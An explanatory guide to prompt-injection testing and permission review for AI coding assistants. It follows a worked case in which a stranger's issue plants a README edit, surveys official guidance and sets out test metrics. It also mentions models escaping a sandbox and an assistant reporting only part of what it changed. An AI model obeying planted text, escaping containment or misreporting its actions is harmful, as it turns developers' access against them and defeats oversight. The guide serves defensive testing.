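# Prompt-Injection Testing and Permission Review for AI Coding Assistants

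## How can text that a coding assistant reads turn into actions?

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to write and change software. Early versions suggested code while a programmer typed. Current ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, also run commands, edit files, install packages and use the network. Assistants that act in these ways are usually called agents. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, says in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers turn on automatic acceptance of these actions. The assistant then works with the developer's full permissions and very little supervision.

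Much of what a coding assistant reads comes from people the developer has never met, including bug reports, web pages, notes that accompany software packages, and replies from online tools. Any of this text could contain a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions that neither its user nor its operator gave. If the model can act as well as write answers, the injection can cause a harmful action on the developer's machine, not just a bad answer. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, which covers a widely used code editor, lists leaked access tokens, leaked confidential files and code that runs without the user's explicit consent. Security guidance therefore recommends that organisations test assistants for prompt injection, review their permissions, and audit the models, data and add-ons behind them.

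### The working loop

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, often called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex.

1. The developer types a task. The harness puts it into a prompt, together with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the machine.
2. The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens (numbers that stand for pieces of text) and generates more tokens. These amount either to a final message for the developer or to a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder.
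3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness carries it out and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the loop goes round again until a final message comes out.

One task can take hundreds of tool calls. When the developer sends a second message, the model also receives the conversation history, including the earlier tool calls. So text that came in during the first task is normally still in the model's context during the second.

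Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same loop with an example. Told to fix the failing tests, the model might run them, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read those, edit them and run the tests again. The developer doesn't dictate these steps; each depends on what the last one returned. This makes the tool useful, but it also allows a stranger's text to steer it. Anthropic says of the terminal, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

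### One issue, followed through the loop

Suppose a developer maintains a small public program. A user opens an issue, meaning a fault report on the project's page, which says that dates appear in the wrong format. The last line of the issue also asks for a friendly greeting at the top of the README, the text file that introduces the project. The developer reads the title and tells the assistant to fix the issue. (OWASP's first example of injection in development work has the same shape, with a developer who asks for a fix to "issue #123".)

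The model requests the issue, and the harness fetches it and appends it to the prompt, so the stranger's words are now in the same prompt as the developer's request. Over the next few rounds the model finds the date code, changes it and runs the tests. At some point it may also request an edit to the README. The harness handles this edit just like the one that fixed the dates. Both change files in the project folder using the write access the developer granted for the bug, so the README can be changed without anyone stealing a password or breaking into anything.

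There are several places where the greeting could be stopped, and it is surprising how many of them it gets past.

Some products filter text before the model receives it. GitHub removes hidden characters from what users write to its Copilot cloud agent, so the model doesn't receive HTML comments, for instance, which are text in a page's source that readers don't see. This filter wouldn't remove the greeting request, which is in plain view. The agent also accepts work only from people with write access to the project, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. That rule keeps the stranger from starting the agent, but it doesn't prevent this attack because the developer started the agent in good faith.

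The model may ignore the line. If it doesn't, the assistant may still need to show an approval prompt, which lets the user allow or refuse an action before the assistant takes it. GitHub calls these prompts a key safety mechanism for agents that run on a developer's own machine. Whether one appears depends on the settings. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before every file edit, while in "accept edits" mode it changes the README without asking. Recent versions start terminal and VS Code sessions in a third mode, "auto", where a classifier (an automated check that sorts actions into risky and acceptable) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. A greeting in a README hardly seems risky, so the classifier is unlikely to block it.

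A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the assistant's commands can reach, regardless of the model's output. It would not help here either, because a sandbox that lets the assistant repair the project's files will normally let it edit the README. It would help a great deal if the planted line had pointed the assistant to a private file elsewhere on the machine or to an unknown server. GitHub's cloud agent, for example, works behind a firewall that by default blocks connections to unauthorised hosts, in an environment that lasts only for the session.

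The remaining safeguard is human review. In Microsoft's description, the cloud agent can only push its work to separate branches (parallel copies of the code), automated workflows wait until someone with write access approves them, and the person who asked for the work cannot approve the result. Someone else should therefore see the odd change to the README, but they may miss it. OWASP says the most common review failure in this kind of work is looking at the expected change and missing the rest. If the developer notices the edit later, it is easy to undo because Claude Code saves a snapshot of each file before changing it. These snapshots don't cover changes to a remote database or a live service.

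### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the person who talks to the model supplies the hostile text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in five countries, describes a scenario that fits this definition. An insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The insider has no right to delete the logs, but the agent has the access to do so and deletes them.

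In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in text that the system will later read, instead of sending them to the system directly. The issue in the example works this way. So does a case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In that case, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden an instruction to approve theirs in its text. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and by February 2023 *Not what you've signed up for* had demonstrated the indirect kind on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on test applications that the researchers built.

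For a developer working alone, direct injection is a minor risk because they could run the harmful command themselves. Indirect injection is serious because it gives someone else some of the developer's access, which that person didn't have before.

### The confused deputy

Computer security calls this the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

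The user had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own and its user's, and "no way to keep them apart". A confused deputy is a highly privileged program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The coding assistant in the example has the developer's authority but takes some of its direction from an issue written by a stranger.

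The engineers first addressed Hardy's problem by giving the compiler a way to declare whose authority it was using for each file it opened. Hardy preferred a more thorough design in which a program receives a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Users can then hand over only files they already control. Both remedies work because the compiler writes statistics and debugging output in separate parts of its code, so a programmer can attach the right authority to each. A language model does not process the developer's instructions and a stranger's in separate parts of its code.

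### Why the NCSC expects no complete fix

David C bases the argument on a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language that programs use to query a database. If a website pastes a visitor's input into a query, the visitor can type something that the database will execute. Developers can fix this with parameterised queries, which keep the input separate from the command so that the database can never interpret it as an instruction. This works because a database engine distinguishes commands from stored values.

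A language model receives both the developer's request and the issue text as tokens, and it only predicts the next token from the ones so far. It has no built-in separation between instructions and data, so it can't be protected by an equivalent of SQL's parameterised queries. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and that a model is an "inherently confusable deputy".

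Prompts carry labels. Codex, for example, gives every item in its initial prompt a role, and the roles are ranked by priority. David C and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) both accept that marking untrusted text makes injection harder. The survey describes role labels and delimiters as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. The label is only one of the things that influence the model's output, and other text sometimes influences it more.

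The argument is based on how models work, not on measurements, and David C hedges it ("very possible", "a good chance"). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities and security firms, goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. The survey is more hopeful. It treats stronger separation as an open research problem and suggests, among other things, training models to respect labels such as "untrusted document". None of the three describes a model that has a reliable boundary now, and an organisation has to base its decisions on the assistants it can get.

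Better separation would not remove every difficulty, because developers want assistants to follow some of the instructions they find. An issue may explain how to reproduce a fault, and an assistant that refused to follow those steps would be useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general point that users give agents incomplete instructions and expect them to fill in the rest from what they come across. Even a model that could tell perfectly who wrote each sentence would need some rule about which sentences to obey. The same stranger wrote the request for a greeting and the request to fix the dates, and the two look much alike.

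If the risk can't be eliminated, designers can still limit its effects. David C recommends that they assume the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and constrain those tools with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code whose behaviour does not depend on a model's judgement. The article also repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the example, an assistant that has read a stranger's issue could then do only what a stranger can do on a public project, which is to propose a change and wait for a maintainer to accept it. GitHub's separate branches and approvals come fairly close to that. Defences that go further, by designing the whole system to keep trusted and untrusted input apart,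 are a separate subject. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model.

In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorized, the NCSC published interim advice that again recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC plans to replace this advice with formal guidance.

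### Boundaries around the assistant

An issue is only one of the ways injected text can reach a coding assistant. OWASP maps the parties involved in agentic coding, with the agent at the center and a trust boundary wherever text, access or credentials pass between the agent and another party.

| Party | What passes between it and the agent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tasks, permissions, approvals | The agent has all of the developer's access, and nobody approves its actions |
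| Repository content | Issues, comments, README files, package changelogs | Outsiders write some of this, and it can work as instructions |
| Model provider | Code and other context | Credentials or private code leave the organisation along with the rest |
| MCP servers | Tool descriptions, tool calls, replies, sometimes credentials | A server misdescribes a tool, or changes it after approval |
| Build pipeline | Proposed changes, secrets, deployment access | An outsider's proposed change steers an agent that can reach the organisation's secrets |

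An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an assistant through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Its replies go into the prompt like any other tool output, and its actions may fall outside the assistant's own protections. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A developer who has switched on the sandbox could easily assume that it covers those tools too.

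The build pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and releases software, often holds powerful credentials. Some organisations run agents inside it to review proposed changes. On a public project anyone can propose a change, so these agents routinely read strangers' text inside a system that may also hold the organisation's secrets. OWASP calls this "confused deputy at scale".

OWASP also singles out rules files, which are text files in a project, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that give the assistant standing instructions. They are part of the repository, so an outsider can propose an edit to one, and an agent with write access can edit one itself. The assistant then reads any planted line as an instruction in later sessions, even after the original issue is closed.

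The greeting could reach the README only because the stranger's text got into the prompt, the model followed it, and the assistant had write access to the file. An injection test measures how often the assistant carries out planted instructions, at least those the testers thought of. It doesn't measure how much harm a successful injection would cause, which depends on the assistant's permissions and requires a separate review. Tight permissions don't make the model harder to mislead. Both checks also cover the assistant's components only as they are on the day of the check. The operator of an MCP server can rewrite a tool's description the following week, and the assistant will read the new text with the same access as before, so the components need their own audit.

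## Who has published guidance, and what standing does it have?

Most of the guidance on these checks comes from national cyber security agencies, the UK government's digital service and OWASP, and all of it is voluntary. OWASP's "Top 10" documents are lists of risks. The agencies mostly recommend what to do about a risk, but often don't explain how an organisation would know that it had done enough. OWASP's verification standard, AISVS, is more exact because it consists of testable requirements, which an assessor can mark as met or not met for a particular system.

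### Guidance for coding assistants

ANSSI and BSI, the French and German cyber security agencies, wrote *AI Coding Assistants* (2024) together. ANSSI published it on 4 October 2024 for managers and developers (ANSSI, 2024). The assistant it describes is typically a code editor plug-in that offers several suggestions for the developer to choose from. The report already covers indirect injection. In one example, an attacker hides instructions in a package's documentation, and the assistant then suggests harmful code to the developer.

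ANSSI and BSI hold providers mainly responsible for defending against prompt injection, and advise users to ask their provider what it has done. That made sense when most assistants could only make suggestions. But an organisation that lets an assistant run commands has to decide which files and credentials the assistant can reach, because the provider can't. ANSSI and BSI's short passage on extensions that act on a programmer's behalf has held up best. The agencies recommend limiting these extensions and auditing how they could affect development, production and build systems.

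The UK government's guidance is newer but describes much the same kind of product. The government added it on 5 June 2025 to *AI Insights* (2025), a series for departments and other public bodies. The Government Digital Service (GDS) wrote it, according to Computer Weekly's *GDS publishes guidance on AI coding assistants*. The current text in *AI Insights* dates from 18 December 2025, and GDS also offers it to private organisations.

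GDS applies the ten principles of the government's AI Playbook to coding assistants, so the document covers contracts, licences and training as well as security. It treats code completion and chat as the typical uses. Its security advice concerns dangers such as plug-ins of unknown origin and package versions that a model has made up, but the document never mentions prompt injection. One heading calls the assistants' output deterministic, while a later passage warns teams not to rely on a specific response because the models are not deterministic.

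OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* applies much more closely to current assistants. It is undated but describes the tools of 2026, and it covers only the risks that AI adds to software development. Its fourteen sections are mostly dos and don'ts for developers, on subjects including issues, MCP servers, rules files and agents in the build pipeline.

Some of these items are nearly testable. For instance, OWASP recommends an automatic check that flags every proposed change to a known rules file, and an assessor could see immediately whether a project has one. Other items depend on judgement, such as the recommendation to restrict the agent to the minimum files it needs for the task. Two assessors could easily disagree about what the minimum is. The cheat sheet has no procedure for testing an assistant with planted instructions.

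### Guidance for agents of every kind

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* has the most official weight. Six agencies wrote it: the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and the NSA in the US, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) dates it 1 May 2026, while the NSA's announcement (2026) is dated 30 April, presumably because of the time difference.

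The guidance is written for people in government, critical infrastructure and industry. The agencies describe five groups of risk, which concern privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, the structure of connected systems, and accountability. They also recommend practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and mark each part for developers, vendors or operators. A company that buys a coding assistant is mainly an operator, so the parts on deployment and operation apply to it most directly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that operators also use the earlier parts when choosing a product. None of the advice is specific to coding assistants.

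To help readers work out what could go wrong, the agencies refer them to OWASP's project on generative AI and to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the non-profit MITRE. They also warn that some existing lists concentrate on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents.

OWASP had by then published a separate list for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced it in December 2025 as the work of hundreds of contributors. Its review board included experts from NIST (the US standards agency), Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Alan Turing Institute. The codes stand for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative:

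- **ASI01, agent goal hijack:** hidden instructions redirect the agent.
- **ASI02, tool misuse:** the agent uses a legitimate tool destructively.
- **ASI03, identity and privilege abuse:** the agent acts beyond its intended scope, for example with leaked credentials.
- **ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities:** someone tampers with a component that the agent loads while running.
- **ASI05, unexpected code execution:** ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code.
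- **ASI06, memory and context poisoning:** planted text changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards.
- **ASI07, insecure communication between agents:** forged messages misdirect other agents.
- **ASI08, cascading failures:** a false signal spreads through automated systems and grows.
- **ASI09, exploitation of human trust:** a polished explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action.
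- **ASI10, rogue agents:** the agent conceals things or acts on aims of its own.

The first, third and fourth entries correspond roughly to injection testing, permission review and component auditing. Sotiropoulos and colleagues link most of the ten entries to a real incident or a demonstrated attack. This is good evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often they happen or which mitigations work.

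OWASP's older list, which covers applications built on language models, now has a firmer basis. On 2 September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced a new edition that draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. In the announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that "excessive agency" now ranks third. The term roughly means that a system has more access or autonomy than its task requires. Bargury calls it the risk on which the experts and the incident data agree most clearly. That supports permission review, although the ranking can't reflect incidents that nobody noticed or reported.

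In the same announcement, OWASP said it had accepted the Agent Control Standard as a donation. This standard covers runtime enforcement, meaning controls that apply while an agent is working. Several companies that sell security products praise the new documents in the announcement, but they also sponsor the OWASP project, so their praise is not independent evidence that the documents work.

### AISVS and its testable requirements

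OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is modeled on an older OWASP standard for web applications. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and OWASP wants assessors to be able to verify every requirement. AISVS leaves governance and risk assessment methods to other frameworks.

The chapters cover:

1. Training data
2. Input validation
3. Model lifecycle and change control
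4. Infrastructure, configuration and deployment
5. Access control and identity
6. The supply chain for models
7. Model behaviour and output control
8. Memory, embeddings and vector databases (stores that a model can search)
9. Orchestration and agents
10. The Model Context Protocol
11. Robustness against deliberate attack
12. Monitoring, logging and the detection of anomalies

Each requirement also has one of three levels, and an organisation chooses a target level according to the risk of its system.

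| Level | Requirements | Where OWASP recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential baseline controls | Every AI application, including low-risk internal tools |
| 2 | Standard controls for sensitive data or consequential decisions | Production systems, products for customers, personal data |
| 3 | Advanced controls against sophisticated attacks | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical systems, regulated industries |

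OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems and does not set a separate level for coding assistants. An assistant that can change the code of a customer product probably belongs at level 2 or above, even if it looks like a low-risk internal tool.

A citation such as v1.0-C9.4.3 identifies a single requirement. v1.0 is the version of the standard, C9 is the chapter on orchestration and agents, 4 is the section on agent identity, and 3 is the requirement: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." OWASP advises including the version because a later release may change the numbering or wording. A citation without a version refers to the latest text, so a contract that omits it could come to require something neither party has read. Version 1.0 will not change, but OWASP is preparing the next minor release.

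The same example shows a limit of testable requirements. An assessor can easily check whether a rotation schedule exists, but a company that replaced its agents' credentials once every two years would meet the requirement as worded. For each requirement, OWASP's accompanying wiki describes the attacks it addresses, how to audit it and the known gaps, including how mature the available tools are. An organisation would still have to decide for itself how often to rotate credentials.

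The buyer of a coding assistant also can't check all 12 chapters directly. For example, the provider holds the training data, which the buyer normally never sees. OWASP suggests citing individual requirements when evaluating vendors, which may be the most practical use of the chapters the buyer can't check directly.

### NIST's unfinished work

NIST plans to publish "control overlays" for AI systems. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls, adapted from a general baseline, with supplementary guidance. The baseline for these overlays is SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls.

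The overlays for agents do not exist yet. NIST released its concept paper in August 2025 and has proposed five use cases, including one for single agents and one for multiple agents working together. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offers only an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January 2026. The project changed its name from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026, after an executive order required US government departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents keep their original titles.

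Other NIST work on agents is at an early stage too. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and mitigations for them, and is taking comments until 18 December. The classification will give testers and auditors a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't set requirements. NIST is also publishing a blog series on how organisations identify agents and authorise what they do. The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October.

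NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is a finished document that sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. Its definition excludes actions that an adversary directed, and therefore successful prompt injections, which a reader looking for advice on injection could easily miss. Some of the practices, such as keeping evidence and being able to shut an agent down, would still be useful after an injection.

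### What each document covers

| Document | Kind and scope | Injection testing | Permission review | Model and data supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI and BSI, 2024 | Advice on coding assistants | No test; ask the provider about its defences | Brief; limit and audit extensions | Providers should vet training data; users should record their assistants and libraries |
| UK Government, 2025 | Advice on coding assistants | None | Mostly about production secrets and deployment | Trusted vendors, plug-in versions and packages; no audit of training data |
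| Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2025 | Risk list for agents | Names the risk | Names the risk | Names the risk, mainly for components loaded at runtime |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, 2026 | Advice on agents | Recommends adversarial testing in general terms | Detailed, but not specific to coding | Registers of components and bills of materials; little on training data |
| OWASP, cheat sheet | Advice on coding agents | Lists the routes for injection; no test procedure | Detailed and specific to coding | Detailed on packages, MCP servers and rules files; little on models |
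| OWASP, AISVS 1.0 | Testable requirements for AI systems | Chapters on input validation and robustness | Chapters on access control, agents and MCP | Chapters on training data and on the supply chain for models |

None of the six documents gives an injection-testing procedure specific to coding assistants. An organisation has to put together its own, for instance by taking the attack routes from the cheat sheet and the form of the requirements from AISVS. Permission review is better covered, because the cheat sheet lists the specific files, credentials and settings that a reviewer should check.

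Buyers have less guidance on models and data, where they depend on what the provider discloses. Government agencies have begun to address this with a joint document on bills of materials for AI, which list a system's components. ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* gives the document's date as 13 May 2026.

### Legal standing

Neither these documents nor their publishers' announcements mention a law or procurement rule that makes any of them compulsory. The NSA says organisations are "encouraged" to adopt the six agencies' recommendations. The agencies say their text is general and not legal advice, and they accept no liability for the consequences of relying on it. GDS often writes "must" and "never", but presents its document as guidance and tells teams to follow their own organisation's policies and assurance processes as well.

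Voluntary guidance can still become binding if a customer writes it into a contract, as a supplier would then have to meet any AISVS requirement the contract included. Official bodies also lend authority to documents they didn't write. The six agencies' further reading includes OWASP's list for agents and ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The UK's NCSC presents the same standard as a source of best practice for agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. These endorsements don't oblige a private company to test its coding assistant, but a company that had ignored all of the guidance might find that hard to justify after an incident.

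### Which tasks are suitable for an agent?

Official advice conflicts on how cautious to be. The six agencies write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". GDS is more relaxed about coding assistants. It tells senior leaders that banning or delaying them lowers productivity, makes developers less happy, and leads staff to use unapproved tools anyway. It also says that the closer a team's development platform is to good practice, "the less concern you should have" about the risks.

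GDS describes good practice as working in the open, protecting the main branch of the code, keeping production secrets separate and auditing access to them, deploying in stages, and testing and scanning code before release. It warns that an assistant may bring unacceptable risks if a team develops, maintains and deploys a service from a single environment.

The guidance conflicts partly because GDS wrote about assistants whose suggestions a programmer accepts or rejects, while the agencies wrote about systems that take actions themselves. Most of GDS's practices apply when a change is moving into the shared code or the live service. Branch protection could therefore help a reviewer catch the planted greeting, but it would not stop an assistant from sending a private file to a stranger before anyone proposes a change. Working in the open leaves less code to keep secret, but it could also make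 injection easier.

Neither side supports its position with security measurements. GDS's guidance followed a four-month government trial of GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist with more than 1,000 engineers. Computer Weekly reports time savings equal to 28 working days a year for each developer. The engineers used only 15% of the generated code without edits, which the responsible department took as a sign that they were checking it. But people edit code for many reasons, and none of the reported results concerns attempts to mislead the assistants.

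The agencies' limit is hard to apply because they don't list the tasks that count as low-risk. Correcting a date format on a separate branch, for example, may be low-risk even in a sensitive payment system. Elsewhere the agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. That gives GDS's position some support, since a change that waits for review is much easier to reverse than one that goes straight into the live service. The agencies also describe a gradual increase in access and autonomy, and approval rules for high-stakes actions. An organisation that did only low-risk work would hardly need those rules.

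Two of the six agencies have since given less restrictive advice. On 24 July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended beginning with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC, in interim advice in August, recommended robust sandboxes for higher-risk deployments, so the agency evidently expects some organisations to go beyond lower-risk uses.

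The remaining dispute is about how much control an organisation needs before it gives an agent sensitive work. In May the NCSC said an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. GDS's practices alone don't meet that condition for an assistant that runs commands, because they keep production secrets out of its reach but include no sandbox and no limits on its commands or network access.

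## How is a coding assistant tested for prompt injection?

Testers plant instructions in text that the assistant will read, give it ordinary work, and count how often it follows the planted instructions. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* has one of the fullest public procedures, with nine steps for testing prompt injection in AI systems of every kind. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies give more general advice on evaluation and on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

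OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* lists 32 tests for applications, models, infrastructure and data. It has separate tests for prompt injection (AITG-APP-01), indirect prompt injection (AITG-APP-02) and the limits of an agent's behaviour (AITG-APP-06). A buyer can use these IDs to ask a vendor exactly what it tested, since an assistant that resists its own user's tricks may still follow instructions in an issue written by a stranger. OWASP classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for work at an early stage.

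### Deciding what to test

A test starts with a threat model, which sets out who might attack the system, what text they could get the assistant to read, and what harm could follow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using threat models to define test scenarios, including unusual ones. On the public project with the date fault, a stranger can open an issue or propose a change but can't edit the main code. Testers who planted text directly in the main code would be measuring a different attack, by someone who already has write access.

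The OWASP AI Exchange recommends starting from a set of known attacks and tailoring it to the system. A generic set written for chatbots won't test a coding assistant's tools. Testers can set aside attacks whose results the organisation would accept. The maintainer might accept an attack that only produces a friendly greeting, for instance, but not one that leaks an access token. The Exchange advises keeping the unused attacks, because the system's use or the organisation's tolerance for risk may change.

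The testers also list every source of untrusted content. For a coding assistant, these include issues, web pages and the replies of MCP servers. The Exchange recommends testing each source. A filter on issues, for example, may not cover web pages. The Exchange also recommends deciding in advance how much testing is enough, and reporting any gaps in coverage as findings. If the report doesn't list those gaps, a reader who sees "no successful injections" can't tell whether anyone tested the MCP servers.

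### An isolated copy with the real settings

The six agencies recommend testing agents in a sandbox before production. Dummy secrets make this safer, because a fake access token does no damage if it leaks. If the token appears in network traffic, the testers also know that the assistant sent it. The sandbox has to actually isolate the agent, though, as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 showed.

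The copy should otherwise match the system that developers use. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends using the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, and sending the planted text through the same filters. If testers send the text directly to the model, they don't test the rest of the product.

Small differences in settings can greatly affect test results. If developers work in auto-approve mode and testers don't, approval prompts may stop actions in the test that would go ahead in real use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating an agent at different levels of autonomy, and with different tools, models and resources, such as web access. An organisation that allows several modes therefore needs to test each one separately.

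### Ordinary tasks, with and without planted text

The tasks should be ordinary, such as fixing the date fault, because in an indirect injection the developer's own request is harmless. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends first confirming that the safeguards work under normal conditions. Otherwise testers can't tell a safeguard that never worked from one that the attack defeated. They can then repeat the tasks with the planted text in place.

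They also need to know that the text reached the model. For systems that search a store of documents, the Exchange says testers should first check that the search returns the planted document, and only then check whether the model acts on it. Likewise, if a coding assistant fixes the dates without opening the web page that contains the planted text, the run is no evidence that it resists injection.

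The Exchange recommends testing single requests and longer conversations separately, because resistance to one message doesn't predict resistance over a whole session. With a coding assistant, an issue from one task may still be in the model's context during the next.

Where possible, the testers set up an automatic check for the effect of each planted instruction. In the example, they could compare the README before and after the run. The Exchange says that checking effects is typically better than scanning what the model writes. An assistant might add the greeting but report only that the dates now work, and a tester who read only that final message would record a safe run. An assistant might also announce an action that the sandbox then blocks.

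The testers therefore need records that don't depend on the assistant's account. The six agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs, and isolating agents so they can't write to those logs.

A program can easily detect that a file has changed, but not whether a code change subtly weakens security. The Exchange suggests using human inspection or a second AI model where simple pattern matching fails. Either can misjudge a run, so testers should report who or what judged it.

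### Repeats and retests

The same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs, so a single run is weak evidence. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to repeat the test and report rates, not a single pass or fail. Each finding should include the steps to reproduce it and how often it recurred.

In the Exchange's procedure, a system fails if the organisation judges the harm too severe to accept, given how likely the attack is. Testers should assume that attackers already know the attacks in the test set. The likelihood of an indirect injection then depends on whether an attacker can place text, unnoticed, where the assistant will read it. That is often easy on a public project. An alert can change the verdict if someone would respond to it in time. The Exchange also warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because it seldom happened in testing.

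A test result applies only to the configuration tested, so a new model, tool or setting requires a retest. The Exchange recommends testing regularly, at least before deployment, and again after a fix. The six agencies recommend evaluating agents continuously during development.

Automation makes prompt-injection testing affordable. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025), a paper from the security training organisation SANS, reports that automated tests at the build stage can evaluate how well a system's guidelines protect against prompt injection.

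### What testers count

The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the assistant carried out the planted instruction. Testers have to decide what counts as carrying it out. Suppose the assistant requests the change to the README and the user refuses it at the approval prompt. The injection misled the model, but the file is unchanged. This run counts as a successful attack if the testers are measuring the model, but not if they are measuring the whole product, including its user. Either choice can be reasonable, but the rate means little unless the testers report which one they made. They should also report whether the total includes runs in which the planted text never reached the model.

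An assistant that refused all work would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers also measure task success, the share of runs in which the assistant did what the developer asked, both with and without an attack. They also need to count false alarms, where a safeguard blocks or flags something harmless. The OWASP AI Exchange calls this "positive testing" and considers it essential, because security mechanisms can make a system much less useful.

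In an invented example, testers run the date task 100 times with a clean issue and 100 times with the greeting request added. They then install a filter that blocks suspicious issues and repeat all 200 runs.

| Measure | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dates fixed, clean issue | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Dates fixed, greeting request added | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Greeting added to the README (attack success) | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
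| Clean issue blocked (false alarm) | 0 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

The filter reduces the attack success rate from 20% to 2%, but it also blocks a quarter of the harmless issues. Anyone can now stop the assistant from fixing a fault by adding a suspicious line to the report. Before the filter, the assistant must have both fixed the dates and added the greeting in at least 10 of the runs with the planted request, and measuring only task success would not have revealed those injections.

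False alarms also add up over a long task. If a safeguard checks every tool call and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones, a task with 200 calls will have two unnecessary interruptions on average.

### Reading a low rate

Suppose a vendor reports an attack success rate of 1%. An attacker who can post one issue can usually post many, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds may matter more than the success rate per attempt.

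An attempt with a 1% chance of success fails with probability 0.99. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, then 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is about 63%. For a success rate *p* and *n* independent attempts, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the same 1% rate, it is about 10% for ten attempts and about 95% for 300.

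Now suppose that the testers ran 300 independent attempts and none succeeded. It's tempting to read this as a rate of zero. But if the true rate were 1%, all 300 attempts would still fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, which is about 5%. Higher rates would make a clean result less likely than that. Statisticians express this by saying that the result rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs:

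- 30 runs without a success allow a true rate of up to about 10%.
- 300 runs allow about 1%.
- 3,000 runs allow about 0.1%.

Together, the two calculations mean that a vendor could truthfully report 300 attempts with no successes, and an attacker with 100 independent attempts might still have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

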